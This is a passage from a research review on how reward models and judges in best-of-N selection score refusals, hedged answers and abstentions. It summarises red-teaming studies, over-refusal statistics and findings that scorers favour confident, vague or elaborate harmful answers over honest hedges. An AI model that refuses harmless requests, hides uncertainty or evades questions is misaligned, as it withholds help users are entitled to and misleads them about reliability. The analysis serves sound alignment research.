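The Skywork model came close to the ideal of ranking refusals first for harmful requests and last for harmless ones. StableLM nearly always ranked refusals first for harmful requests, but it usually ranked them first for harmless ones too.

The two Tülu models are the most informative pair because they are the same size and each learned from 60,000 comparisons, but the comparisons came from different sources. One model used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" data, for which annotators' work included marking the more harmful of two responses. The other used Chatbot Arena data, which consists of ordinary votes from the site that Pasch studied. The model trained on those votes scored an elaborate harmful answer above a plainer refusal in about 92% of comparisons. This is consistent with how rarely users in Pasch's study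 voted for refusals, and it suggests that a reward model can learn that preference and apply it where refusing was right.

But style explains much of the result. When the refusal was the more elaborate response, the same Arena-trained model scored it higher 87% of the time. A scorer like this penalizes short, plain text more than it penalizes refusals, so a long refusal with headings and a list of alternatives might well be selected.

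The harmful half of the test also has a weakness. The refusals came from GPT-4o and the harmful answers from a much smaller model, so a scorer could do well by preferring GPT-4o's writing. That wouldn't help in best-of-N, where every candidate comes from the same model. The prompts are also mostly clear-cut, so high scores show that a reward model can tell a refusal from instructions for robbing a bank, but not how it handles requests on which reasonable people would disagree.

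A few high-scoring harmful answers are enough to displace refusals in a large pool. Suppose half the candidates for a harmful request are refusals, and 2.8% of the harmful answers outscore all of them, matching the Skywork model's error rate in the second column. Best-of-16 would then return a refusal about 80% of the time, and best-of-64 only 41%. If the scorer instead preferred every harmful answer on 2.8% of prompts and every refusal on the rest, refusals would win about 97% of the time for either pool size. RM-Bench's results are compatible with both cases because it has only one refusal and one harmful answer per prompt, each in three styles.

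### Which refusals score well

A pool may contain several kinds of refusal, and a scorer can favour one kind over another. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of responding to a risky request: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to a safer topic, partial compliance and full compliance. Partial compliance gives general information on the subject but leaves out anything the user could act on. The paper classes it as a refusal, although it contains no statement of refusal.

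In all, 480 people rated 3,840 responses. Each participant received a neutral-sounding request and a harmless or malicious motive to imagine. For example, the motive for requesting classic jokes was either to compile a light-hearted book or to find jokes to use against a group of people.

Participants liked full compliance best. Among the refusals, they preferred partial compliance, which lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The imagined motive made very little difference to the ratings overall. Participants who imagined having bad intentions were also happiest when the model complied, which is a good reason not to use user satisfaction to measure whether a refusal was warranted.

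Zheng and colleagues then had five reward models and GPT-4o, acting as a judge, score the same five kinds of response. Partial compliance often scored lowest among the refusals. When the prompt stated a malicious motive, several scorers ranked flat refusals highest, which the participants had liked least. For requests that looked harmless, most scorers preferred full or partial compliance when the motive was harmless and flat or explained refusals when it was malicious.

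The reward models agreed less about 440 requests that looked harmful. Two of them, QRM-Gemma and a Tülu model, ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while the others ranked it lower. Swapping one well-regarded reward model for another could therefore, by itself, make a system more or less likely to refuse these requests.

On prompts with an obvious bad motive, best-of-N probably favors flat refusals over partial compliance. Zheng and colleagues also found that nine language models seldom produced partial compliance, and a response that is rare and low-scoring has almost no chance of being selected from a pool of 16.

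It is debatable whether that would be a loss. Zheng and colleagues favour partial compliance because it keeps people engaged without giving them dangerous details. But they define it as a response that seems cooperative while being deliberately vague, so a user with a legitimate need may not realise that the model has held something back. After a plain refusal, that user would at least know to look elsewhere, so it might be reasonable for a scorer to mark down vague answers.

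### An early system that selected for evasiveness

The evidence so far concerns scores for individual responses or pairs. Anthropic also tested selection itself, which seems to have favoured caution. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 crowdworkers to try to get language models to say harmful things, a practice known as red teaming. One of the systems generated 16 responses at each turn and ranked them with a preference model (another name for a reward model).

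The paper's introduction describes this as returning the best of 16. According to the methods section, the crowdworker saw the two least harmful responses and chose the more harmful one, which makes the test slightly harder for the system than ordinary best-of-16.

Crowdworkers rated the success of their attacks from 0 to 4 after each conversation. By that measure, the system with selection was the hardest to attack at all three model sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, over nearly 4,000 attempts. It resisted attacks better than both a model given examples of good behaviour in its prompt and one trained by reinforcement learning against the same preference model.

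Selection also did better on a second measure, the preference model's own harmlessness score, although at 52 billion parameters the reinforcement-learning model did equally well. This is weaker evidence because the selection system used the same score to choose its responses. The crowdworkers' ratings are independent of that score, but they are noisy. When other people reviewed a sample of conversations from two of the systems that didn't use selection, agreement about which attacks had succeeded was only poor to fair.

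Ganguli and colleagues believe the system was hard to attack because its responses "tend to be harmless by being evasive". This was their impression from reading the conversations, and they didn't report refusal counts before and after selection. If they were right, the survival ratio for evasive responses was above 1 on these prompts.

The preference model plausibly favored evasive replies because of its training data. Crowdworkers had compared pairs of responses and marked the more harmful one, which would rarely be an evasive reply. Ganguli and colleagues knew that a model can be harmless simply by being unhelpful, so they also trained the preference model on helpfulness comparisons. The responses still seemed evasive, which suggests that this didn't fully solve the problem, at least on hostile prompts. Much of the caution was probably warranted, since most of those prompts were attempts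 to cause trouble. The experiment didn't measure how the system treated harmless requests.

### Setting the score of a refusal on purpose

Developers need not leave the ranking of refusals to whatever their annotators happened to prefer. Mu, Helyar and colleagues, in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a method from OpenAI that writes the ranking down. A policy first assigns each prompt to one of three types: those that call for a brief refusal, those that call for a more sympathetic one (as with self-harm), and those the model should answer. Each type has its own order of merit. In a simplified example, the rules for the first and last types are:

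| Rank | Prompt that calls for a brief refusal | Prompt the model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Refuses without judging the user | Answers helpfully |
| Less good | Refuses but judges the user | Answers unhelpfully |
| Unacceptable | Complies | Does not comply |

A language model acting as grader estimates the probability that each of several simple statements is true of a response, such as "contains an apology" or "refuses". The method adds these probabilities, multiplied by weights, to the score of an ordinary reward model:

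$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i$$

Here $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the ordinary score, $\phi_i$ is the probability for statement i and $a_i$ is its weight. Mu and colleagues generated four responses of known rank for each of about 6,700 prompts, then adjusted the weights so that better responses outscored worse ones by a margin. There are so few weights that a laptop can fit them in minutes.

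The ordinary reward model in this work was trained only on comparisons of helpfulness, yet on prompts that called for a refusal, it didn't separate ideal refusals, judgmental refusals and forbidden content. It seems to have scored refusing and complying about equally, unlike the Arena-trained Tülu model, which put short refusals firmly at the bottom. Adding the rules produced the intended order.

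Mu and colleagues used the combined score for reinforcement learning, so their final results are about trained models. Human evaluators checked how often each model avoided unsafe content and how often it avoided refusing harmless requests:

| Training signal | Avoided unsafe content | Avoided unwarranted refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% |
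| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

At first, the human safety comparisons produced a model that refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation. Mu and colleagues traced this to the comparisons for harmless prompts, only a third of which included a low-ranked refusal. Across the safety data, good refusals outnumbered bad ones by three to one, and the reward model gave unwarranted refusals almost the same score as helpful answers. The safety comparisons made up just 1% of the reward model's training data. Mu and colleagues fixed the problem by inserting stock refusals as bad examples, and the 84.7% in the table comes from the corrected version.

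A reward model needs training examples of wrong refusals to learn that a refusal can be wrong, and a small gap in that data can make it rank refusals too high for a whole class of prompts. Conversely, too few examples of good refusals would presumably make selection remove warranted refusals.

Rule-based scoring needs an accurate grader, and average accuracy on the simple statements was 94% for the largest grader but 44% for the smallest. It also needs each prompt to be classified correctly, because the ranking of responses depends on the prompt's type and a classification mistake reverses it. If a harmful request were misclassified as "should answer", the scorer would penalise refusing it.

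*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) also scores responses differently for harmful and harmless prompts. For a harmful prompt, the final answer's score is 1 minus the highest harm rating from an automatic moderation tool. For a harmless prompt, the score is the average of a reward model's and a judge's ratings of helpfulness. Neither score gives credit for refusing in itself. On a harmful prompt, a flat refusal and a safe, useful alternative can both score close to 1, while on a harmless prompt a refusal should score badly because it doesn't help.

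The title refers to a competition between two parts of one response to a harmful prompt. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it gets one reward for harmful reasoning, up to a cap, and another for a safe answer. The idea is that a model can better tell whether a request is dangerous after following a dangerous reading of it to its end. Each reward applies only to its own part of the text. When Kim and Kumar instead applied the sum of the two rewards to the whole response, harmful reasoning kept increasing and spread to harmless prompts, where the answers became less helpful.

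Their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.930 on a combined measure of resisting attacks and answering harmless but alarming prompts. The version trained on summed rewards scored 0.910, and one trained with no reward for harmful reasoning scored 0.892. So a model can refuse less without becoming easier to attack, at least at this size.

To use either scheme for best-of-N, a deployed system would have to classify each prompt as harmful or harmless before choosing a scoring rule. In training, the developer already knows which prompts are harmful. Without that classification, Kim and Kumar's safety score alone would rank a refusal the same as any other harmless text, and their helpfulness score alone would probably rank it near the bottom.

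### When refusals gain and when they lose

Whether a scorer ranks refusals below answers depends mainly on what people were asked to judge in its training comparisons. If they judged which reply was more satisfying, the scorer tends to rank refusals lower, especially short ones, even when the request was harmful. If they judged which reply was more harmful, the scorer tends to rank refusals higher, and it can do so even for harmless requests if the data contains too few unwarranted refusals. With good examples of when to refuse and when to answer, a reward model can learn to rank refusals according to the prompt.

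The best reward models of 2024 had largely learned to tell warranted refusals from unwarranted ones on clear-cut requests. Best-of-N with one of them should keep most warranted refusals and remove most unwarranted ones, provided the pool is small or the scorer's errors are confined to a few prompts. The risk is greater with a scorer trained on general user votes, or with an ordinary judge applied to unsorted traffic, where Pasch's results put w below one half. It is probably greatest for borderline requests, because they are the most likely to produce a mixed pool and reward models disagree on them most.

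## Do scorers penalise hedged answers?

Users in Pasch's study barely penalised ethical disclaimers, but those disclaimers were about harm, whereas hedges are about uncertainty over the facts. A hedge's effect is easier to isolate than a refusal's because an experimenter can add a hedge to an answer without changing anything else.

### One answer in two wordings

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran this test on five reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including the model that led RewardBench 2 at the time. The fourth comes from the research institute AllenAI, and the fifth is an older, much weaker OpenAssistant model built on the DeBERTa network.

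The questions came from four sets: grade-school maths, the academic subjects of MMLU, factual questions with plausible wrong answers (PlausibleQA), and a mixture of reasoning tasks from BigBench. Together they supplied about 27,000 test questions. Each answer appeared in two wordings, "The answer is 12" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12". With C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one and U for the added uncertainty, Fein and colleagues define the ideal order of scores as

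$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

A scorer should rank plainly stated right answers highest, then hedged right answers, then hedged wrong answers, and plainly stated wrong answers lowest.

The table averages the published results over the four question sets, giving each set equal weight. The last column shows how much less often the reward model picked the right answer over an unhedged wrong one when the hedge was added to the right answer.

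| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats the same answer stated plainly | Hedged right answer beats a plain wrong one | Accuracy lost by hedging the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 points |
| DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 points |

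All five models scored the plain wrong answer above the hedged wrong answer, though the ideal order is the opposite. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Skywork-Llama-8B, the leader on RewardBench 2, picked the right answer about 73% of the time when neither answer was hedged and 46% when only the right one was. Given a hedged right answer and a plain wrong one, best-of-N would return the wrong answer more often.

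The one exception among the 20 combinations of model and question set was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, where it preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer 62.6% of the time. On maths, it did so only 5.6% of the time, so a test on one subject can be a poor guide to how a scorer treats hedges on another.

These percentages imply that hedged answers would rarely be selected from a larger pool. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer in all 16 candidates and hedges in half of them, using exactly these two wordings. Skywork-Llama-8B would return the hedged version for only about 5% of questions, a survival ratio of roughly 0.11. Real pools are more varied. The test also used a single stock phrase that gave no reason for the doubt and was unrelated to how sure any model was. A hedge like "ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, so ask a pharmacist" adds information, and a scorer might well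 reward it.

### A small human preference and a large score gap

The penalty predates the current generation of reward models. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang et al., 2024) tested the same DeBERTa model on questions about capital cities, paired with 30 common ways of opening an answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that stressed confidence, such as "I'm certain it's", scored 0.82, and uncertain ones scored −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and uncertain openings corresponds to a prediction that people would choose the plain one in 99.7% of comparisons.

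People's preferences were far milder. Zhou and colleagues searched the preference datasets behind that reward model for expressions of certainty and uncertainty. Uncertain wording appeared in 5.02% of the responses annotators rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. In direct comparisons, annotators chose uncertain texts 9% less often than plain ones. They also slightly preferred plain texts to emphatically confident ones.

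Even that small difference may overstate the annotators' dislike of hedging. A writer who is unsure of the facts probably hedges more and writes a worse answer, and an annotator who rejects that answer may not care about the hedge. The reward model can still learn to treat hedging as a sign of low quality, and it would then penalise hedges in good answers too.

When Fein and colleagues retested the DeBERTa model on complete answers, it had the smallest penalty of the five models. Zhou and colleagues had scored little more than the opening words, which may explain why the gap they found looked so extreme. The larger penalties in the newer, more accurate reward models are more worrying.

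Training also affects how many hedged answers are available to select. Zhou and colleagues found that base models from the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families used more uncertain than confident expressions, and that the pattern reversed in versions trained with human feedback. Across nine chat models from 2023, only 5% of responses to ordinary multiple-choice questions contained any expression of certainty or uncertainty. If a current model hedges that rarely, many pools of 16 responses will contain no hedges, and a scorer that penalises hedges will remove the few that appear.

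### Does a hedge on a right answer deserve a lower score?

A scorer with access to the correct answer should arguably prefer that answer without a hedge, because "I'm not entirely sure" makes it less useful. Fein and colleagues also put the unhedged correct answer first in their ideal order. But this doesn't explain why a hedged correct answer scores below an unhedged wrong one, or why a wrong answer scores better without its warning.

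In a user experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants saw trivia questions and the opening words of an AI system's answers, then decided whether to rely on the system or look the answer up. They relied on the system about 90% of the time when the opening was plain and about 10% of the time when it expressed uncertainty. In later rounds with complete answers, participants earned one point for relying on a right answer, lost one point for relying on a wrong answer, and earned nothing for looking it up.

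Combining those reliance rates with those payoffs gives an expected value for each kind of response:

| Response | Expected points |
|---|---|
| Right, plain | +0.9 |
| Right, hedged | +0.1 |
| Wrong, hedged | −0.1 |
| Wrong, plain | −0.9 |

Fein and colleagues proposed the same order. A hedge leaves the user 0.8 points worse off when the answer is right and 0.8 points better off when it is wrong, so with these values it is worthwhile whenever the answer is less than 50% likely to be right. If relying on a wrong answer lost the user nine points, as it might for a question about medicines, the hedge would be worthwhile up to a 90% chance of being right.

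Needless hedges did harm participants' decisions. In one version of the game, the system hedged on five correct answers during the first 20 questions, and participants made the right decision only 66% of the time in those rounds. Once the hedges became reliable, participants' accuracy rose to 98%. In another version, the system was confidently wrong five times. Participants did somewhat better in those rounds, at 76%, but reached only 86% afterwards. Each version had just 25 participants, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that overconfidence does more lasting harm than needless hedging.

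Penalising hedges would also be defensible if the scorer did so only when it could identify the right answer. Fein and colleagues checked this by separating questions on which the reward model ranked the plain right answer first from those on which it ranked a wrong one higher. In the second group, the model evidently treated the right answer as a mistake, so it should have scored that answer higher when it was hedged. Skywork-Llama-8B still scored the plain wording higher 87% to 100% of the time, depending on the question set, compared with 93% to 100% when it ranked the answers correctly. Its preference for plain wording therefore depended little on whether it identified the right answer.

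### Judges that have the answer key

Hedging should matter even less when the judge has a reference answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a test that covers two kinds of grading. In one, the judge uses a reference answer to decide whether a response from GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing chatbot to a question is correct. In the other, it chooses between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction. The researchers used GPT-4o to add common expressions of certainty or uncertainty to the responses, then had people check that the results sounded natural.

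The table shows each judge's accuracy before and after a hedge was added to the correct response. The middle column covers GPT-4's correct answers, and the last column covers choices in which the incorrect response was left unchanged.

| Judge | Marks a correct answer as correct | Chooses the correct response over an incorrect one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% → 47.8% | 77.0% → 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% → 91.8% | 88.5% → 72.0% |
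| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% → 77.4% | 77.3% → 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% → 88.5% | 92.9% → 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% → 73.7% | 93.3% → 88.3% |

GPT-4o lost 19 points of accuracy when judging GPT-4's hedged answers, even though it was given the reference answer. GPT-4-turbo improved slightly on the same task, but it too lost accuracy when choosing between two responses. Some of the added hedges were close to abstentions. One began "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then named an actor. A strict grader might fairly treat that as not answering, but ordinary hedges seem unlikely to deserve the same treatment.

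Hedging had almost no effect on human graders' accuracy. Nine people in three groups graded the same 100 items in different wordings, and their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. This is consistent with the mild dislike of hedges in the preference data, because the graders judged correctness, while the annotators judged which text was better. It suggests that people can ignore hedging when the task requires it.

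The last column is the closest to best-of-N. In that column, the stronger judges did much better than the reward models in Fein and colleagues' test. GPT-4o lost 5 points, while the three Skywork models lost 23 to 31. The comparison is rough because the questions and hedges differed. All the EMBER judges date from 2024 or earlier, and more capable judges were generally more robust, so current judges may do better still.

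Responses of similar quality are harder to choose between, and a hedge can decide the outcome. With Llama-3-70B as judge, GPT-4o's responses beat GPT-3.5-turbo's 58.6% of the time. That rate fell to 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses only. Candidates from a single model are also often close in quality, so a judge with this bias could discard hedged responses more often than its accuracy on clear right-or-wrong pairs would suggest.

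### Confidence labels

Some systems ask a model to state its confidence as a number or label, which makes the effect of confidence on the scorer's ratings easier to measure. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took responses from RewardBench and attached random confidence scores, 7 to 10 for high and 0 to 3 for low. The reward models they tested consistently rated the high-confidence copy of a response above the low-confidence copy, both for responses that RewardBench marks as better and for those it marks as worse. When the worse response had the high confidence score and the better one had the low score, the models rated the worse response higher much more often than they did without confidence scores.

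One of those models was ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, which had handled refusals well in Lambert and colleagues' tests. A reward model can therefore favour refusals when they are appropriate and still have a crude bias towards confident answers.

Fein and colleagues ran a similar test with the labels low, medium and high. They checked whether each reward model preferred a higher label on the right answer when it had also ranked that answer first. A correlation of 1 would mean that the preferred label tracked the model's accuracy perfectly. The correlations ranged from 0.001 for DeBERTa to 0.350 for Skywork-Llama-8B, with the other three models at 0.068, 0.182 and 0.271. Even Skywork-Llama-8B's preferred labels gave only limited information about when confidence was justified.

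### Removing the hedging direction

Fein and colleagues also tried to repair the reward models without retraining them. A reward model turns each response into an activation, a long list of numbers, and its last layer converts that list into a score. They looked for a direction in this space of numbers that corresponds to hedging, then removed it:

1. They ran the reward model on hedged and plain versions of the same answers, from questions kept separate from the test, and recorded the activation at the end of each response.
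2. They subtracted the average plain activation from the average hedged activation and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p.
3. For each new response with activation h, they measured how far h extends along p and subtracted that part:

$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

4. They passed h′ to the reward model's last layer, which produced a new score.

If the score is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, two responses whose activations differ only along p now receive the same score. The parts of the activation at right angles to p affect the score as before, so the repair can in principle remove the effect of hedging and keep the evidence about whether the answer is correct.

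It worked well on the original test. Hedging a right answer had previously lowered accuracy by 9.4 to 30.6 points. The loss was now between −3.6 and 1.8 points, where a negative loss means that hedging helped slightly. The four newer models scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher 60% to 70% of the time on average, and DeBERTa did so 46% of the time. In the hypothetical pool of 16 identical wrong answers, the survival ratio for Skywork-Llama-8B would rise from about 0.11 to 1.2.

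With the hedging direction removed, all five models still scored the plain right answer above the hedged one in most cases where they ranked a question's answers correctly (55% to 77%, depending on the model and question set). When they ranked the answers wrongly, they usually scored the hedged version higher, though two Skywork models still tended to favour the plain wording on maths. The repair therefore didn't simply make the models favour hedges. Their scores apparently reflected more clearly how well they could identify the right answer.

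Accuracy on RewardBench 2 changed by at most 0.6 points for the four newer models, and Skywork-Qwen-8B improved from 85.4% to 86.0%. DeBERTa fell from 26.4% to 24.2%, but it was already close to the 25% expected from guessing among four responses.

Some evidence also suggests that the direction captures more than one stock phrase. Fein and colleagues found 257 RewardBench 2 comparisons in which the repair changed the preferred response, and had GPT-5.1 rate how much uncertainty each response expressed, from 1 to 10. The newly preferred responses averaged 3.29 and the previously preferred ones 2.40. As intended, the newly preferred responses expressed more uncertainty on average, though they typically still expressed little.

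They tested repaired reward models in best-of-64 selection, but only with the direction for response length. On maths questions, that repair raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. For open-ended prompts, they built a new length direction from similar prompts instead of reusing the one from maths, which suggests that a hedging direction might also need rebuilding for each kind of task. The pairwise results suggest that the hedging repair would let more warranted hedges through in real candidate pools, but they did not test this directly.

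Removing a direction can also destroy useful information. With confidence labels, full removal raised Skywork-Qwen-8B's correlation from 0.182 to 0.386 but cut Skywork-Llama-8B's from 0.350 to 0.129. Subtracting half as much left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation at 0.353. A developer would have to tune how much to subtract for each reward model.

### Teaching a scorer when confidence is justified

Leng and colleagues instead trained the reward model further. They made four copies of each training pair, with high and low confidence scores on both the better and the worse response, and trained the model to prefer high confidence on the better response and low confidence on the worse one. Afterwards it favoured the low-confidence copy of bad responses. They then used it to train a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and tested that model on grade-school maths. Calibration error, the average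 gap between how confident a model says it is and how often it is right, was 6.44 points lower than with the uncorrected reward model, and accuracy was 2.73 points higher.

Their other method leaves the reward model alone. The system removes the stated confidence from a response, scores what remains, and then adjusts the score:

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here r̂ is the score without the confidence statement, r̄ is a running average of past scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Full confidence doubles the score's distance from the average in the same direction, while zero confidence sets the score to the average. Higher stated confidence therefore raises the score of an above-average answer and lowers the score of a below-average one.

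Leng and colleagues used this formula only in training. In best-of-N, it would favour a strong answer stated confidently if at least one candidate scored above the average. If all the candidates scored below it, the least confident would tend to win, which is roughly what a user would want when the model can't answer a question well. For this to work, the reward model would have to tell good answers from bad ones, and its scores would have to be comparable across prompts, which the Bradley-Terry objective does not guarantee.

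### Vague answers and hedged training data

Scorers often favour answers that commit to very little, which seems to be some evidence against a penalty for hedging. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to research questions so that they made many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. Four reward models disagreed with the majority of human raters on more than half of the pairs of original and rewritten responses, and they chose the vague version far more often than people did. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used as judges, also leaned towards the vague versions.

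A vague answer is different from a hedged one. "Exercise supports health and enhances well-being" is vague but expresses no doubt. "I think it lowers blood pressure by about 5 points, but I'd check" is hedged, yet it makes a specific claim. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that annotators may penalise vague claims less because they are harder to prove wrong. A vague answer without hedges would then appeal to scorers both because it expresses no doubt and because it is hard to disprove. If so, best-of-N could replace an honest "probably 1648" with a confident paragraph about the seventeenth century, which would not tell the user the likely date or that it is uncertain.

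Training also reduced reward models' disagreement with people on vague answers. It fell by 22.8 points after Bharadwaj and colleagues added examples in which a specific response beat a vague one, while average scores on RewardBench barely changed.

An accidental result suggests that training data can also change how a reward model scores hedging. Puri and Prakash (2026, *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*) trained Skywork-Llama-8B on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers in which the preferred answer was more polite, as a harmless comparison for a study of harmful advice. The more polite answers happened to contain 37% more hedging words. After training, the correlation between more hedges and a higher score rose from 0.07 to 0.26 on separate test pairs.

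Hedging may not have caused that change, because the polite answers were also 29% longer and 41% of them contained an exclamation mark. The starting value of 0.07 showed no general penalty for hedging words in full-length advice, even though the same reward model nearly always rejected "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in Fein and colleagues' test. The test pairs set sound advice against harmful advice, and that difference dominated the scores and could have hidden a modest penalty. Still, the severe penalties measured on one-line answers may not apply to a "usually" or a "might" in the middle of a paragraph.

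The polite training also had the side effect of making the reward model prefer the harmful response in 9.5% of the 799 test pairs, which it had never done before. Puri and Prakash suggest that hedging might be partly responsible, since the harmful responses contained more hedges on average. Rewarding hedges regardless of content could therefore raise the scores of bad advice that sounds careful. Training pairs like those of Leng and colleagues, which reward doubt only on the worse response, should carry less of that risk.

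## Abstention when the checker rewards only correct answers

A scorer that penalises hedging can still give a hedged answer credit for its content, but an abstention contains no answer to credit. A verifier that estimates the probability that a response is correct should give "I don't know" a score of about 0, because those words never match the answer key. Even a wild guess should score higher, because it has some chance of matching.

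Suppose a model abstains in 60% of its samples for a question, and any answer outranks an abstention. Best-of-8 then abstains only if all eight candidates do, which happens with probability 0.6⁸, or 1.7%. Selection therefore cuts the abstention rate from 60% to 1.7%, a survival ratio of 0.03. In all other cases the system returns the highest-ranked answer, even if it has only a 5% chance of being right.

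This problem can arise even when the verifier estimates correctness perfectly, because the system treats the probability of being correct as the whole value of a response. It therefore doesn't penalize wrong answers or reward caution. The biases against refusals and hedges, by contrast, are errors that better training data can reduce.

Checkers with access to the truth are a partial exception. A program that runs code against a complete set of tests scores both a wrong answer and an abstention 0, so they tie. If no candidate passes and the system breaks ties at random, it selects abstentions in proportion to their share of the candidates. A learned verifier gives a wrong guess a small positive score, so the guess always beats the abstention.

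Common benchmarks use the same scoring. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, points out that four prominent tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and maths all give zero for declining to answer, while random guessing on a four-option question earns 0.25 on average. On such tests, replacing abstentions with guesses can raise the score but never lower it. *Is That Your Final Answer?* (2025) adds that studies of extra computation at answering time report results only for systems that answer every question.

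### What an abstention should score

The alternative is to charge for mistakes. Give a correct answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

$$p - L(1-p) = (1+L)\,p - L$$

Answering beats abstaining when this is above 0, which means

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With L = 1, a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct answer gains, so answering has a better expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 50%. With L = 9, the threshold is 90%. An answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected score of +0.4 when L = 1 and −2.0 when L = 9, so abstaining can be unwarranted in a pub quiz but warranted for a drug dose. Correctness-only scoring sets L = 0, so the threshold is 0 and any guess that might be right has a better expected score than abstaining.

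A best-of-N system can apply this rule in three steps:

1. Set aside the abstentions and score the remaining candidates.
2. Take the candidate with the highest estimated probability of being correct.
3. Return it if the estimate is above L/(1+L), and otherwise return "I don't know".

This is equivalent to adding an abstention with a score of L/(1+L) to every pool, so the system can abstain even when no candidate did.

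Unlike ordinary best-of-N, this rule needs scores that are probabilities, which rules out the purely relative scores of an ordinary reward model. (Reward models with a minimum acceptable score, covered in the next section, are one way round this.)

### Why the threshold must change with N

The highest of N estimates tends to be too high, because a candidate can come first by being good or by getting a lucky error. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives its size for a related problem, picking the best of several proposed changes to a system. If the measured scores have standard deviation σ, and a fraction h² of their variance reflects real differences, then the winner's score overstates its true value by an average of

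$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_N$$

where κ_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, about 1.77 for N = 16 and 2.34 for N = 64. If half the variance is noise and σ is 0.1, the winner's estimate is about 9 percentage points too high at N = 16 and 12 points too high at N = 64.

It might seem that a well-calibrated verifier, whose 90% estimates are right 90% of the time, would escape this. It need not. Suppose half of all questions are easy for a model, which always answers them correctly, and half are hard, and it always gets them wrong. A verifier gives a high score to 95% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones. For a single response, a high score means a 95% chance of being right. But a hard question gets a fresh chance at a mistaken high score with every extra candidate:

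| Candidates | Hard questions with at least one high score | Chance that a high-scoring winner is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 4 | 19% | 84% |
| 16 | 56% | 64% |
| 64 | 96% | 51% |

With L = 9, returning a high-scoring answer is worthwhile at N = 1, where its expected score is +0.5. At N = 16, the expected score falls to about −2.6, even though the verifier and its scores are the same.

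Real verifiers show the effect in a milder form. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) calibrated verifiers on individual responses, then used them for selection. At N = 16, confidence in the selected answers exceeded their accuracy in 111 of 113 combinations of answering model and verifier. When one verifier chose from 32 candidates, 78% of the selected answers with 80–90% stated confidence were correct. Acceptance thresholds set to allow 5% errors on single responses allowed more than 5% in 44 of 67 combinations at N = 16.

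A developer can correct for this by calibrating scores on the responses that best-of-N selects. The developer runs the whole procedure on questions with known answers, using the N planned for deployment, and measures how often the selected responses in each score range are right. The developer then applies the threshold to those corrected probabilities, and has to repeat the calibration if N changes.

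That can mean losing many answers. In the made-up example above, a system with L = 9 and 16 candidates would have to abstain on everything if it used only the winner's score.

Looking at the whole pool can recover some of those answers. In the example, an easy question gets about 15 high scores out of 16 and a hard one gets about one, so they are easy to tell apart. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) trains a verifier that scores all the candidates together. Its confidence in the chosen answer was better calibrated than when verifiers scored each candidate alone. It also chose the right answer from 64 candidates 58.7% of the time on problems from AMC12, an American school maths competition, compared with 55.2% for the best alternative.

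### Selection experiments

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested the final step of the rule by itself. Their system generates one answer, estimates its probability of being correct, and releases it only if the estimate exceeds a threshold τ. Because there is only one candidate (N = 1), the winner's curse does not arise. They tested Qwen3-14B on short factual questions, 2,000 from TriviaQA and 500 from NQ-Open.

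A correct answer scored 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ and an abstention 0. Dividing these scores by 1 − τ gives the scheme above with L = τ/(1 − τ). The two thresholds tested, τ = 0.65 and τ = 0.85, correspond to L of about 1.9 and 5.7.

They compared three ways of estimating the probability. The raw filter asks the original model whether its answer is true and uses the probabilities of the words "True" and "False". The calibrated filter adjusts that estimate using 500 questions with known answers. The learned selector is a version of the model trained on 8,000 answers labelled right or wrong, then calibrated in the same way. The table averages results over the two thresholds, and its first row shows results when the model decides whether to answer after a prompt that states the threshold.

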